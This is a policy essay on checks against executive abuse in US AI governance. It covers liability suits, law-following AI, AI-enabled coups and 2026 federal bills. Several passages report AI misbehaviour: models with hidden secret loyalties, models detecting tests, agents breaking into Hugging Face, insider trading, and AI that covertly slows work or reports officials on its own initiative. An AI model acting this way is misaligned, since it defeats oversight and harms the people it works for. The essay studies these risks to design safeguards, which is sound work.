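People can sue for damages without a regulator, and they usually do not need the executive's help to collect the money. The Illinois act does not let private individuals sue over violations, but it does not change their existing rights. Most suits over harm from AI therefore rest on much older rules about carelessness and defective products.

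People have already brought such suits against AI companies. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the case on that ground. The judge also let Garcia pursue claims that the app was a defective product. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 that autumn and agreed to settle in January 2026.

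In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility but announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week after the lawsuit. Bad publicity and pressure from politicians probably contributed to both companies' changes, though no federal agency had ordered them.

Insurance can make a company pay for risk before anything goes wrong, because an insurer can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it without an inspection. American insurers have inspected steam boilers on this basis since the 1860s. Unlike the factory owners in Gujarat, an insurer that will have to pay for an accident wants an accurate audit. But insurers need records of past losses to set a price, and few exist for AI. In late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some business policies.

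The executive can still obstruct private lawsuits. Lawyers for people harmed by AI could face executive orders like those against law firms in 2025. The government can also join a private case and ask the judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit to protect state secrets. Five men had accused a Boeing subsidiary of helping the CIA fly them to countries where they said interrogators tortured them.

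Congress can go further and abolish the right to sue. In 2005 it shielded gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, and ended cases already in court. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting AI developers from some claims over professional use of their models if they published technical details about them. The default favours injured people here, because they keep their rights if Congress does nothing.

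That default would disappear if Congress let the executive grant immunity. Another 2005 law lets the health secretary protect the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products from most damages claims, and bars courts from reviewing the decision. A similar law for AI would let a president reward a cooperative developer by cancelling the claims of people it had harmed.

### Harms that come too late or cost too much

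Courts usually award damages only after someone has suffered harm, so a developer that released a dangerous model would owe nothing if no one happened to be hurt. Even after a disastrous attack, victims might be unable to prove which model the attacker had used, especially if anyone could download it. A court can forbid conduct that threatens serious harm, but the person suing normally has to show that the harm is imminent, which is difficult when the developer holds most of the evidence.

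The largest harms would also exceed what any company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing a $2 trillion pandemic. The expected harm is $2 billion, so preventing it would be worth up to that much to society. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is $200 million, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it reason to spend only up to a tenth of what the danger justifies.

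Compulsory insurance pays only up to the policy's limit. Each American nuclear plant must carry about $500 million of private cover and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together, the insurance and the fund provide roughly $16 billion. In return, Congress capped the industry's liability at about that amount, and victims of a larger accident would have to ask Congress for more. AI developers could pool their risks in the same way. A fund of that size would have covered the damage from the NotPetya attack, but would cover less than 1 percent of the damage from a $2 trillion pandemic.

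The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested making developers pay for catastrophic risks when smaller accidents happen. If a model caused modest harm in a way that could easily have been disastrous, a jury could add punitive damages that reflected the possible disaster. The developer would then pay while it still had the money. But the Supreme Court rarely accepts punitive damages of ten or more times the actual loss. A developer whose accident caused $5 million in losses would normally owe less than $50 million in punitive damages, however close the accident came to killing thousands of people.

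## AI systems in place of officials who can refuse orders

Audits and lawsuits can constrain the companies that build AI models, but they do little to constrain how a government uses the models it buys. That use could weaken the rule of law. Presidents usually obey courts partly because they need officials, soldiers and lawyers to carry out an unlawful act, and some of them refuse. AI systems could do the same work without refusing.

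### What human refusal achieves

In October 1973 Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding the White House tapes. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the next official in line dismissed Cox. The public outcry forced Nixon to accept another special prosecutor, who eventually got the tapes. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers held back, and legislators voted the decree down within hours. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

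O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, explains how AI could remove this check. O'Keefe is research director at the Institute for Law & AI, and the argument, which appears under the heading "Scalable Subordinates", has five steps:

1. A president acts through subordinates.
2. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values and their own duty to obey the law, and they lack many of the president's legal protections. They therefore have reasons to resist abuses.
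3. AI systems will be able to do much of their work.
4. Unless the law requires otherwise, a government could have these systems built to obey every order. They would not fear prosecution or suffer "crises of conscience".
5. One bad official can do only limited damage, but one AI system could eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

Officials do not always refuse unlawful orders. They have violated court orders in well over a thousand immigration cases since 2025, and a president can replace those who refuse. But some officials do expose abuses. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib came to light because soldiers or officials spoke up. An AI system built to protect government secrets would not disclose such abuses. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* also predicts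 that AI will weaken the check that comes from tension between agencies.

AI could replace lawyers, analysts and clerks sooner than soldiers. Replacing those officials would be enough to help an executive get around a court ruling, because relabelling a forbidden policy is mostly paperwork. A model could draft a new legal basis for thousands of decisions overnight. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet transformed the executive branch, but they thought existing systems made many of the risks possible.

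The claim about obedience is weakest for today's commercial models, because their developers train them to refuse some requests. But a government can demand versions with fewer limits, as the Pentagon did in its AI contracts.

If an unlawful operation needs 50 people, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing or telling a reporter, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. If AI systems take over all but five of the jobs, it falls to about 23 percent. The true figures would differ because real officials influence one another and leaders pick loyal staff. But an executive could remove most of this check without automating every job. Fifty copies of one model would not replace it, because they would probably all obey or all refuse.

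Replacing officials with AI systems also removes people whom victims can sue. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical prison warden who forges a note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner loses their eyesight as a result. The prisoner can sue the warden for damages under a civil rights law that covers any "person" acting for a state. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner would have no such person to sue. A court might still hold the officials who installed the system liable, but the prisoner would probably have to prove that those officials knew of the danger.

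### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument further in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. They point out that anyone seizing power has needed many people to help and many more to go along. In Berlin in 1920, for example, right-wing troops took the government quarter, but civil servants ignored the new chancellor's orders, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could fight, administer the state and keep the economy running, a small group might no longer need that cooperation.

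The report identifies three developments that would make this more likely. A head of state could openly have military and government systems built to obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty that would stay hidden until the model was in wide use. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack far better than their opponents. A secret loyalty is technically plausible because hidden behaviours can survive standard safety training.

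A sudden coup of this kind still seems unlikely soon, because armies consist mostly of people. Elected leaders who want more power have also found slower, legal methods safer. For AI governance, the more immediate danger is probably an executive that automates its offices for ordinary reasons and later finds that nobody is left to object to an unlawful order.

### What a law-following system has to do

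O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a system that is loyal only to its user an "AI henchman". They propose requiring "law-following AI" instead, at least in high-stakes government work. After a 2025 workshop on the idea, the Institute for Law & AI wrote that such a system would refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. A court injunction alone would not be enough to restrain an AI henchman, because the system would look for ways to serve its user without getting the user held in contempt.

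Suppose the Commerce Department uses an AI system to process export licences, and an official tells it to leave one developer's application unanswered because the developer has sued. A law-following system would need to:

1. find the law that applies, including the export statute, the First Amendment and any court order in force;
2. establish the facts, such as whether similar applications are moving normally;
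3. interpret the law where it is unclear;
4. decide how confident it must be before it refuses;
5. refuse the unlawful step, give its reasons, and carry on with the rest of its work.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues care far more that a government AI system follows the Constitution than that it obeys minor laws, such as those against jaywalking, and they would not require perfect obedience to every law. They would keep AI systems out of sensitive government roles until someone had shown that those systems reliably follow the law. They also suggest that courts could annul directives issued by systems that don't reliably follow it, though an annulment works only if officials accept it.

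In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey a broader field they call legal alignment. Developers could train AI systems to obey legal rules, and could also teach them how judges interpret unclear rules or borrow structures such as agency law, which sometimes requires an employee to ask the employer for clarification. Kolt and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate guide than a company's own list of values because the public in a democracy has some say in it. They regard obeying the law as a minimum, since many harmful acts are legal.

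### When the government's lawyers read an order differently

Suppose a judge finds that a department cancelled some of a developer's contracts to punish it for suing, and forbids the department from ending any more for that reason. Months later, officials instruct the AI system that handles the department's renewals to send notices declining to renew the developer's remaining contracts, under a new cost policy. The government's lawyers say the judge's order does not apply, because letting a contract expire is not ending it. Whether the system should send the notices depends on whose reading of the order it follows.

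The AI system could follow the government's lawyers. The president can interpret the law for the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, so the system would be doing what civil servants normally do. A statute that told it to do otherwise might unconstitutionally intrude on the president's authority, a question that O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave open. But if the system always defers to a memo from these lawyers, it will send the notices and provide no check on an executive that can find a willing lawyer.

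The system could instead rely on its own reading of the law. It might then recognise the new policy as the old punishment under another name, but it might also reach a conclusion that hardly any lawyer shares and act on it in every office at once. Disputes about an AI company raise a further problem, because the system's maker could be the developer that sued or one of its competitors.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues find it more appealing for the system to predict what a court would decide, since courts already settle such disputes. In its prediction, the system could not count on a bribed judge, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon. But many questions about executive power, especially in national security, never reach a court.

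The system should predict whether the judge who issued the injunction would consider the notices a violation, rather than how the Supreme Court would eventually rule. The government often wins on appeal, so a system that predicted the Supreme Court's final view might ignore an injunction it expected to be overturned, even though the department must obey it in the meantime.

The department could instead ask that judge. The contracts would continue for a few weeks, which would do little harm. But if every agency used the same system, one trial judge's answer could change how the whole government behaves. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest having a panel of randomly chosen trial judges from around the country decide disputes over the law that governs these systems. That would reduce any one judge's influence, but it would be too slow for a military emergency.

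The system should probably decline to send the contract notices if it expects the judge to find a violation. The department could then ask the judge to clarify the order, or a named official could send the notices by hand. That official would risk being held in contempt, as officials do now, and could refuse. The system would not have to be right about the law, because its refusal would only return the decision to a person. This approach works less well where delay could lead to deaths, and it requires the department to keep enough staff to do the work.

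Officials could also avoid the problem by not telling the system about the court order. To prevent this, courts might have to publish their orders in a form the system could check itself. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter list automatic compliance with court orders as a question for research. Such compliance is dangerous because a forged or mistaken order would take effect everywhere at once.

### Approval by Congress

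O'Keefe concedes that law-following AI cannot stop a government from exploiting loopholes, because doing so is legal. O'Keefe also proposes that Congress approve particular systems before the executive uses them for the work most open to abuse, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home.

Congress would first ban AI from these uses by default, with exceptions for testing and for narrow systems that are unlikely to displace many officials. To use any other system, the president would send Congress a description of it, its safeguards and its test results. Congress could then approve it by ordinary law, perhaps with an expiry date, limits on who may operate it, and a clause cancelling the approval if the executive broke the conditions. O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. Senators can reject a nominee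 whose judgment they distrust without defining good judgment in law, and Congress could treat an AI system the same way.

The proposal's main strength is that the system stays out of use if Congress does nothing, so the executive needs the legislature's cooperation. The penalties are less dependable. Officials and suppliers who knowingly broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, modelled partly on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not provided. The Justice Department has apparently never prosecuted anyone under that act. It would also decide whether to prosecute violations of the ban, and the president could pardon anyone convicted. Suppliers might still be cautious, because a later administration could bring charges that the current one would not.

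O'Keefe accepts that a gridlocked Congress might block useful systems, and proposes a new office of technical experts to help Congress judge them. A Congress controlled by the president's party could instead approve systems it should block. Orbán's two-thirds majority in Hungary would have approved almost any system he asked for. The ban would also have to become law, which requires either the signature of a president whose power it limits or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

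### Suppliers, developers and loopholes

Without such a law, an executive that dislikes a system's refusals can buy another or adapt an open-weight model. The D.C. Circuit's September 2026 ruling against Anthropic makes this easier, because an official could cite a model's refusals as a supply chain risk. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest technical barriers, such as AI chips that run only certified systems, but a federal certifier would probably answer to the president.

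Refusal also gives power to the developer. A company that decides which laws its model follows, and how strictly, could obstruct an elected government while claiming to obey the law. Kolt and colleagues recognise that AI companies could exercise arbitrary power, and they want outsiders to be able to inspect the instructions that models are given. Limiting the system to declining tasks would help. A model that secretly slowed the work or reported officials on its own initiative would take much more power from the government, and its mistakes would be harder to correct.

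Current systems would also make many mistakes. Kolt and colleagues cite a test in which an AI system traded on inside information. They also note that users can still bypass models' safeguards with prompts and that some models can detect when they are being tested. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which would normally have been a crime if people had done it. Officials could also split an unlawful operation into harmless-looking tasks and give each to a different copy of the model, so that no copy had information about the whole operation.

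*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) argues that a government needs stable tests of what is lawful to make AI decisions reviewable, but that a later government inherits those tests and can study them. In Peterson's example, an executive wants to turn a regulator against its opponents. In an ordinary agency, it would have to persuade many officers to interpret the rules selectively, and some might leak. With an AI reviewer, officials can revise each case until it passes. Peterson's formal model implies that clearer rules and better records deter blatant violations, but past a certain point they can also make quiet abuse easier. Peterson concludes that governments should limit how freely insiders can probe such checks, rather than give them up.

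An AI system that followed the law perfectly would still have helped Hungary's government retire its judges, because parliament had passed a valid law and no court had yet struck it down. Human officials sometimes delay or soften a lawful order that they think is wrong. Kolt and colleagues count this capacity to resist the law among the law's useful features, but warn that letting AI systems choose which laws to obey could erode the rule of law.

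Governments could avoid much of this by keeping AI out of coercive work altogether. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues take no firm position but doubt this would be wise, because citizens would miss out on better services, rival states might not do the same, and regulators may need AI to supervise other AI. A milder rule would require a named official to approve each arrest, prosecution or penalty. The official would need enough time and information to refuse, since someone who approves hundreds of cases a day will rarely notice an unlawful one.

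## Comparing the designs, with the 2026 accord and bills as tests

A rule requiring a named official to approve each arrest or penalty relies on someone the president can often dismiss. Most mechanisms for governing AI have a similar weak point, though not always in the same place. The table compares these mechanisms, using the American executive's behavior in 2025 and 2026 as the main test.

| Mechanism | Who must act | If they do nothing | Punishment test | Defiance test |
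| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's lawsuit against the government | The developer, a judge, and the officials who lost | The government's action stands | Partly passes: customers may leave anyway | Partly passes: officials can try another route |
| Federal AI regulator | People the president can dismiss | Depends on the statute | Fails: the regulator can become the means of punishment | Fails: officials must carry out rulings against them |
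| Federal licence | The licensing office | The model stays off the market, unless the law approves it automatically | Fails: a refusal is itself a penalty | Fails, unless the law lets the developer proceed without officials |
| Contract limits on government use | The developer | Nobody notices a breach | Partly passes: the developer keeps its terms but loses business | Partly passes: refusing needs no ruling, but keeping the contract does |
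| Joint commitment by developers | Several rivals | Each company faces the government alone | Partly passes, if enough join | Partly passes: a joint lawsuit still needs obedient officials |
| Voluntary safety promise | The developer | The promise lapses | Fails, if the developer gives in | Passes: it needs no ruling |
| State disclosure law | The state's attorney general | A developer can ignore the law | Partly passes: federal agencies can penalise firms that comply | Passes: the state collects its own fines |
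| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Models stay on sale | Partly passes: tariffs and export orders may deter enforcement | Passes, within Europe |
| Audits required by a state | The auditor and the state | The public gets no report | Partly passes: auditors may need federal clearances | Passes: publication needs no federal official |
| Proposed whistleblower law | The worker, then the Labor Department | The worker can sue after 180 days | Partly passes: the government can prosecute leaks of secrets | Mostly passes: the employer has to obey, not the government |
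| Lawsuits for damages | Injured people and their lawyers | Nobody pays | Partly passes: the president can target the lawyers | Mostly passes: courts can collect from companies |
| Technical office in Congress | Congress | Congress relies on others' advice | Partly passes: developers may be afraid to share models | Passes: advice needs no ruling |
| Congressional approval of government AI | The president and Congress | The system stays out of use | Partly passes: the president can press suppliers to break the ban | Partly passes: the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute |

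None of these mechanisms fully passes the punishment test. A president who cannot stop a company from publishing a report or refusing a contract can usually still hurt it in other ways, and no single mechanism removes all of those powers.

Whether a design passes the defiance test depends mostly on who has to obey the judge. Courts can take money from a company's bank account, but they need federal officials to reopen a contract or process a licence. So the mechanisms that pass mainly control developers. AI safety rules that work without a law-abiding president are much easier to design than protections for a company against a president who breaks the law. None of the mechanisms that pass would have restored Anthropic's Pentagon work or ended the June export order sooner.

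### Why several checks can fail together

Using many mechanisms at once seems to solve the problem, since a dangerous model would have to get past all of them. Suppose there are five federal checks, each of which fails one time in five: a test by CAISI, a Commerce Department licence, a lawsuit by the FTC, a Labor Department inquiry into a whistleblower's complaint, and an audit by a firm that CAISI accredits. If the failures are independent, all five fail together about once in 3,000 cases (0.2^5, or 0.032 percent).

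But the president can replace the people who run the first four checks, and the audit firm needs CAISI's approval to stay in business. If each check fails exactly when the president wants it to, all five fail together in 20 percent of cases, which is 625 times as often as if they failed independently.

The real figure would probably be somewhere in between. Engineers who assess nuclear plants use a simple model in which a fixed share of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables every component. If that share is only a tenth, the common cause disables all five checks in 2 percent of cases. Separate failures that happen to coincide add almost nothing, so the total is about 2 percent, more than sixty times the figure for independent checks.

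This makes another federal check much less valuable than it looks. If five checks depend entirely on the president, adding a sixth of the same kind leaves the risk at 20 percent. Adding a check controlled by someone else, such as a state attorney general, reduces the risk to 4 percent, even if that official also fails one time in five. A second such check reduces it to 0.8 percent.

These probabilities are invented, and the harder job is working out which actors are really separate. Hungary's courts, prosecutors and media regulator were separate bodies, but one party came to choose the people who ran them. One act of Congress could override the AI laws of all fifty American states, so the states don't amount to fifty separate checks. State officials, European regulators and private plaintiffs might also all rely on the same CAISI test results, and a softened finding would then mislead them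 all. Checks should therefore depend on different actors for their information and money as well as for their appointments.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord also covers internal monitoring and leaves room for later legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

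*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Reuters reports that the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) also agreed to form internal safety teams by that date, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

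The accord's one real strength is that competitors accepted the same commitments at the same time. A company that pays for audits loses less if its rivals pay for them too. The accord also took effect while Congress was still debating.

If the executive does nothing more, the companies will still have auditors, but they will have hired them a month before the standards for internal controls are due. If the task force misses that date, each auditor may end up checking its client against the client's own rules. A company that doesn't hire an auditor breaks its promise but does not violate any law. Board oversight and internal monitoring are even weaker outside checks because the company appoints everyone involved.

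The accord gives the president no new legal power to favour one company, but he may be able to do so without it. He could overlook a friendly company's failure to have an auditor and treat the same failure by a company that criticises him as a security problem. Commerce Secretary Lutnick has already reserved the right to restore export controls if Anthropic breaks the safety promises it made in June. A voluntary promise can therefore carry a severe penalty for one company but not for its rivals.

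Nobody can sue to enforce the accord's promises as law, so the executive can't lose a meaningful court case over them. But the accord doesn't override state law, which may give the promises some force. A company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it may have misled its customers, and a state attorney general might punish it even if the White House chose to ignore the broken promise. California's suit against OpenAI already includes a claim that the company misled the public about its safeguards.

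### Three bills with one regulator

Three proposals in Congress would replace such promises with law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. All three therefore give the central decision to the department that sent Anthropic the June export letter.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The July bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and placed extra duties on the developers that spend the most on AI (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Trahan's November revision, which Obernolte has not formally joined, relies on private verification organisations and sets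 no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It too would use private verifiers. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that Congress had already failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves.

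The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. This Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters of all three proposals will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

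### If the Commerce Department does nothing

Under the MONITOR Act, an inactive department would keep every new advanced model off the market, so an executive could hurt a company just by leaving its application unanswered.

The other two appear to leave release as the default, since the government could block a release but would not have to approve it first. Government inaction would then favour the developer. But a company also has to know what to do if its tests never happen. If the Commerce Department licensed no verification organisations, developers under the FRONTIER Act would have no approved organisation to hire. The SAFE AI Act would need a clear rule for companies whose government evaluators never arrived.

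A department can also keep acting but do too little to be useful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses an OpenAI plan for federal regulation, notes that a federal gate binds "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A president could therefore weaken any of these laws through hiring and budgets, without asking Congress to repeal any part of them.

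The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act is the most robust part of the three proposals because injured people could sue under it whether or not the department had done its job. It would still have the usual limits of a lawsuit for damages, including that some harms are too large for any company to pay for.

Timing is a bigger problem for the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues object that this is a very long wait given the pace of AI. In the meantime, the executive could also halt models without most of the surrounding rules in force. If the act became law in mid-2027, those rules would start around the end of 2028, a few weeks before the next president took office, so the officials who prepared them might never have to apply them.

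### If it favours one company

All three proposals let the same department treat one company more gently than another. The easiest favour to grant would be a quick approval under the MONITOR Act, and might be pressure on a verifier under the FRONTIER Act. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes private testing, welcomed the July bill partly because the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". Verifiers should lose their licences for bad work, but if the department decides what counts as bad work, a verifier that fails the president's favourite developer risks its licence in a way that a lenient one does not.

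The SAFE AI Act avoids this by having the government test models itself, though the evaluators would work for officials the president can dismiss. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers. Government evaluators would probably be more independent of the companies than private verifiers, but they would be less independent of the president. A law could use both and require each to publish its findings when it sends them to the Commerce Secretary.

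The SAFE AI Act's power over the speed of development may let officials grant the most valuable favour in any of the bills. CAISI could require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into making them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. People who fear that AI will soon improve itself beyond human control have good reason to want this power. But a limit that slowed one developer by six months could let its rivals take the market. To reduce the risk of favouritism, Congress could require one published formula for every developer above the same threshold, although even a general formula can be written with one company in mind.

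### If it loses in court

A developer that wins a case under the MONITOR Act would still need the department to issue its licence, so the executive could keep withholding the licence by ignoring the ruling. But if the government wrongly approves a dangerous model and a court cancels the approval, the developer would have to withdraw the model, and the court could enforce that without the department's help.

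The July version of the FRONTIER Act handled emergency orders better. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, and a final order would generally last up to 90 days. Once the order expired, a developer that had won in court would not need the secretary's cooperation.

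The weakness is that the secretary could renew final orders. Even without renewal, a provisional order followed by a final one could last about 135 days, roughly seven times as long as the suspension of Fable 5. If only a judge could renew an order, the expiry date would be much harder to evade.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes due process and emergency powers limited to a "serious and immediate danger". That wording would give a judge a standard to apply. But an executive that lost in court under any of these laws could try export controls next, unless Congress prevented that too.

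### What happens to state laws

All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, and so does the accord. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers in the three areas that SB 53 mostly covers, but states would have kept their general laws and their control over how people use AI. California could probably still have sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, because that case rests on general laws.

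*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the July bill, set nearly the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as California's law does. Overriding state law would therefore have changed who enforced the rules more than which dangers they covered, moving enforcement from officials the president cannot dismiss to officials he can.

The dispute had already hurt the bill's predecessor. Bullock (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026) called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* was more favourable to the July bill, which narrowed the override and generally kept state authority over how people deploy and use AI.

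Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators on a different Senate draft wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and that the draft would also override state AI laws. That design might control developers well under a careful president, but under a hostile or indifferent one, it would have removed the states as a check just when the country most needed one outside Washington.

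### What resistance to abuse costs

Adding independent actors who can each stop a release makes it more likely that safe models will be blocked. If five bodies independently review every model and each wrongly blocks a fifth of the safe ones, the chance that at least one blocks a given safe model is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. It is usually better to give independent actors different powers. One might block models while others publish test results, collect fines or sue for damages.

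Emergency action also gets slower. Malicious software can spread worldwide in hours, and a judge or a congressional committee may need days to understand what a model has done. Requiring a court to approve any restriction before it takes effect would protect developers from a vindictive president, but it could leave a dangerous model running while the court decided.

Elected governments lose some control as well. If an earlier Congress has protected AI officials from dismissal and written detailed standards into law, voters who elect a president promising stricter or looser rules may not get them. Hungary's new government faced this problem when it inherited officials whose terms ran for years.

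Companies gain some of the power that the executive loses. A developer whose model returns to the market when a deadline passes has a reason to delay the regulator until then, perhaps by sending it far more documents than it can read. Limits on government can also suit the company that proposes them. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic had recent experience of how the executive can misuse its powers, but it also had a commercial interest in selling its models.

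Hardened rules are difficult to correct. The 10^26 threshold measures computing rather than danger, so it will miss more dangerous models as developers learn to train equally capable ones with less computing. Congress would have to pass a new law to change a fixed number, while a regulator could change it in months. But a regulator with that power could also use it to exempt a favoured company or target a disfavoured one. A compromise would let the regulator add models to the list quickly, with published reasons, but require a slower process to remove them. This would protect the public from favouritism better than it would protect developers from harassment.

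Peterson finds a related problem with automated government. In the formal model, pressure to modernise an agency can have lasting effects, because a later democratic government may be unable to undo enough of the system to make it safe again. So a safeguard that looks sensible now should come with a plan for removing it, especially if it depends on software that a future executive will control.

### The case for a strong executive

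Many people who worry about AI think these drawbacks are too serious. They fear a weak government more than an abusive one, because AI may cause a disaster before any president has time to build an autocracy. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked for binding safety standards set by the government, not by AI companies. The groups argue that companies have not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow.

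One of Alexander Hamilton's arguments for a single president supports this view. He wrote in 1788 that one person could act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than a group. Those qualities would be useful if an AI system were copying itself between data centres or helping someone release a virus.

Refusing to create new powers may not restrain a president much, because broad old laws already let the executive act, as it did with the June export order. A narrower new law could leave less room for abuse if it replaced those laws where AI is concerned.

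The groups that signed the Senate letter want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, but they do not want the executive to act alone. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further. A week earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had urged Trump to publish the framework the government uses to review models.

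The best reply to the case for a strong executive is that checks can come after an emergency order instead of before it. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the executive will abuse an unchecked power. Because proper use is four times as likely as abuse, the power is worth having only if the harm its speed prevents when used properly is more than a quarter of the damage it does when abused. If the order takes effect at once but the government must then give reasons, defend it before a judge and accept an expiry date, the power keeps most of its benefit and does less damage when abused.

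The Center for American Progress proposes a similar design. The president could restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the decision. These protections would apply "regardless of the authority used", so officials could not escape them by switching to export law.

The congressional override would probably be the weakest part. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the measure and the House fell well short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. If an order instead ended unless Congress or a judge extended it, the executive would have to persuade one of them to keep it in force.

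Asterisk argues that it is safer to err towards decentralised power while the risks of AI are still poorly understood. That is persuasive for lasting rules, which a later president may inherit and misuse, but less so for the first days of an emergency, when waiting for several independent bodies to agree could be the most dangerous choice. Even a short emergency power carries risk, because a judge who misunderstands the evidence might let an order against a dangerous model expire, and the developer could then lawfully put the model back online.
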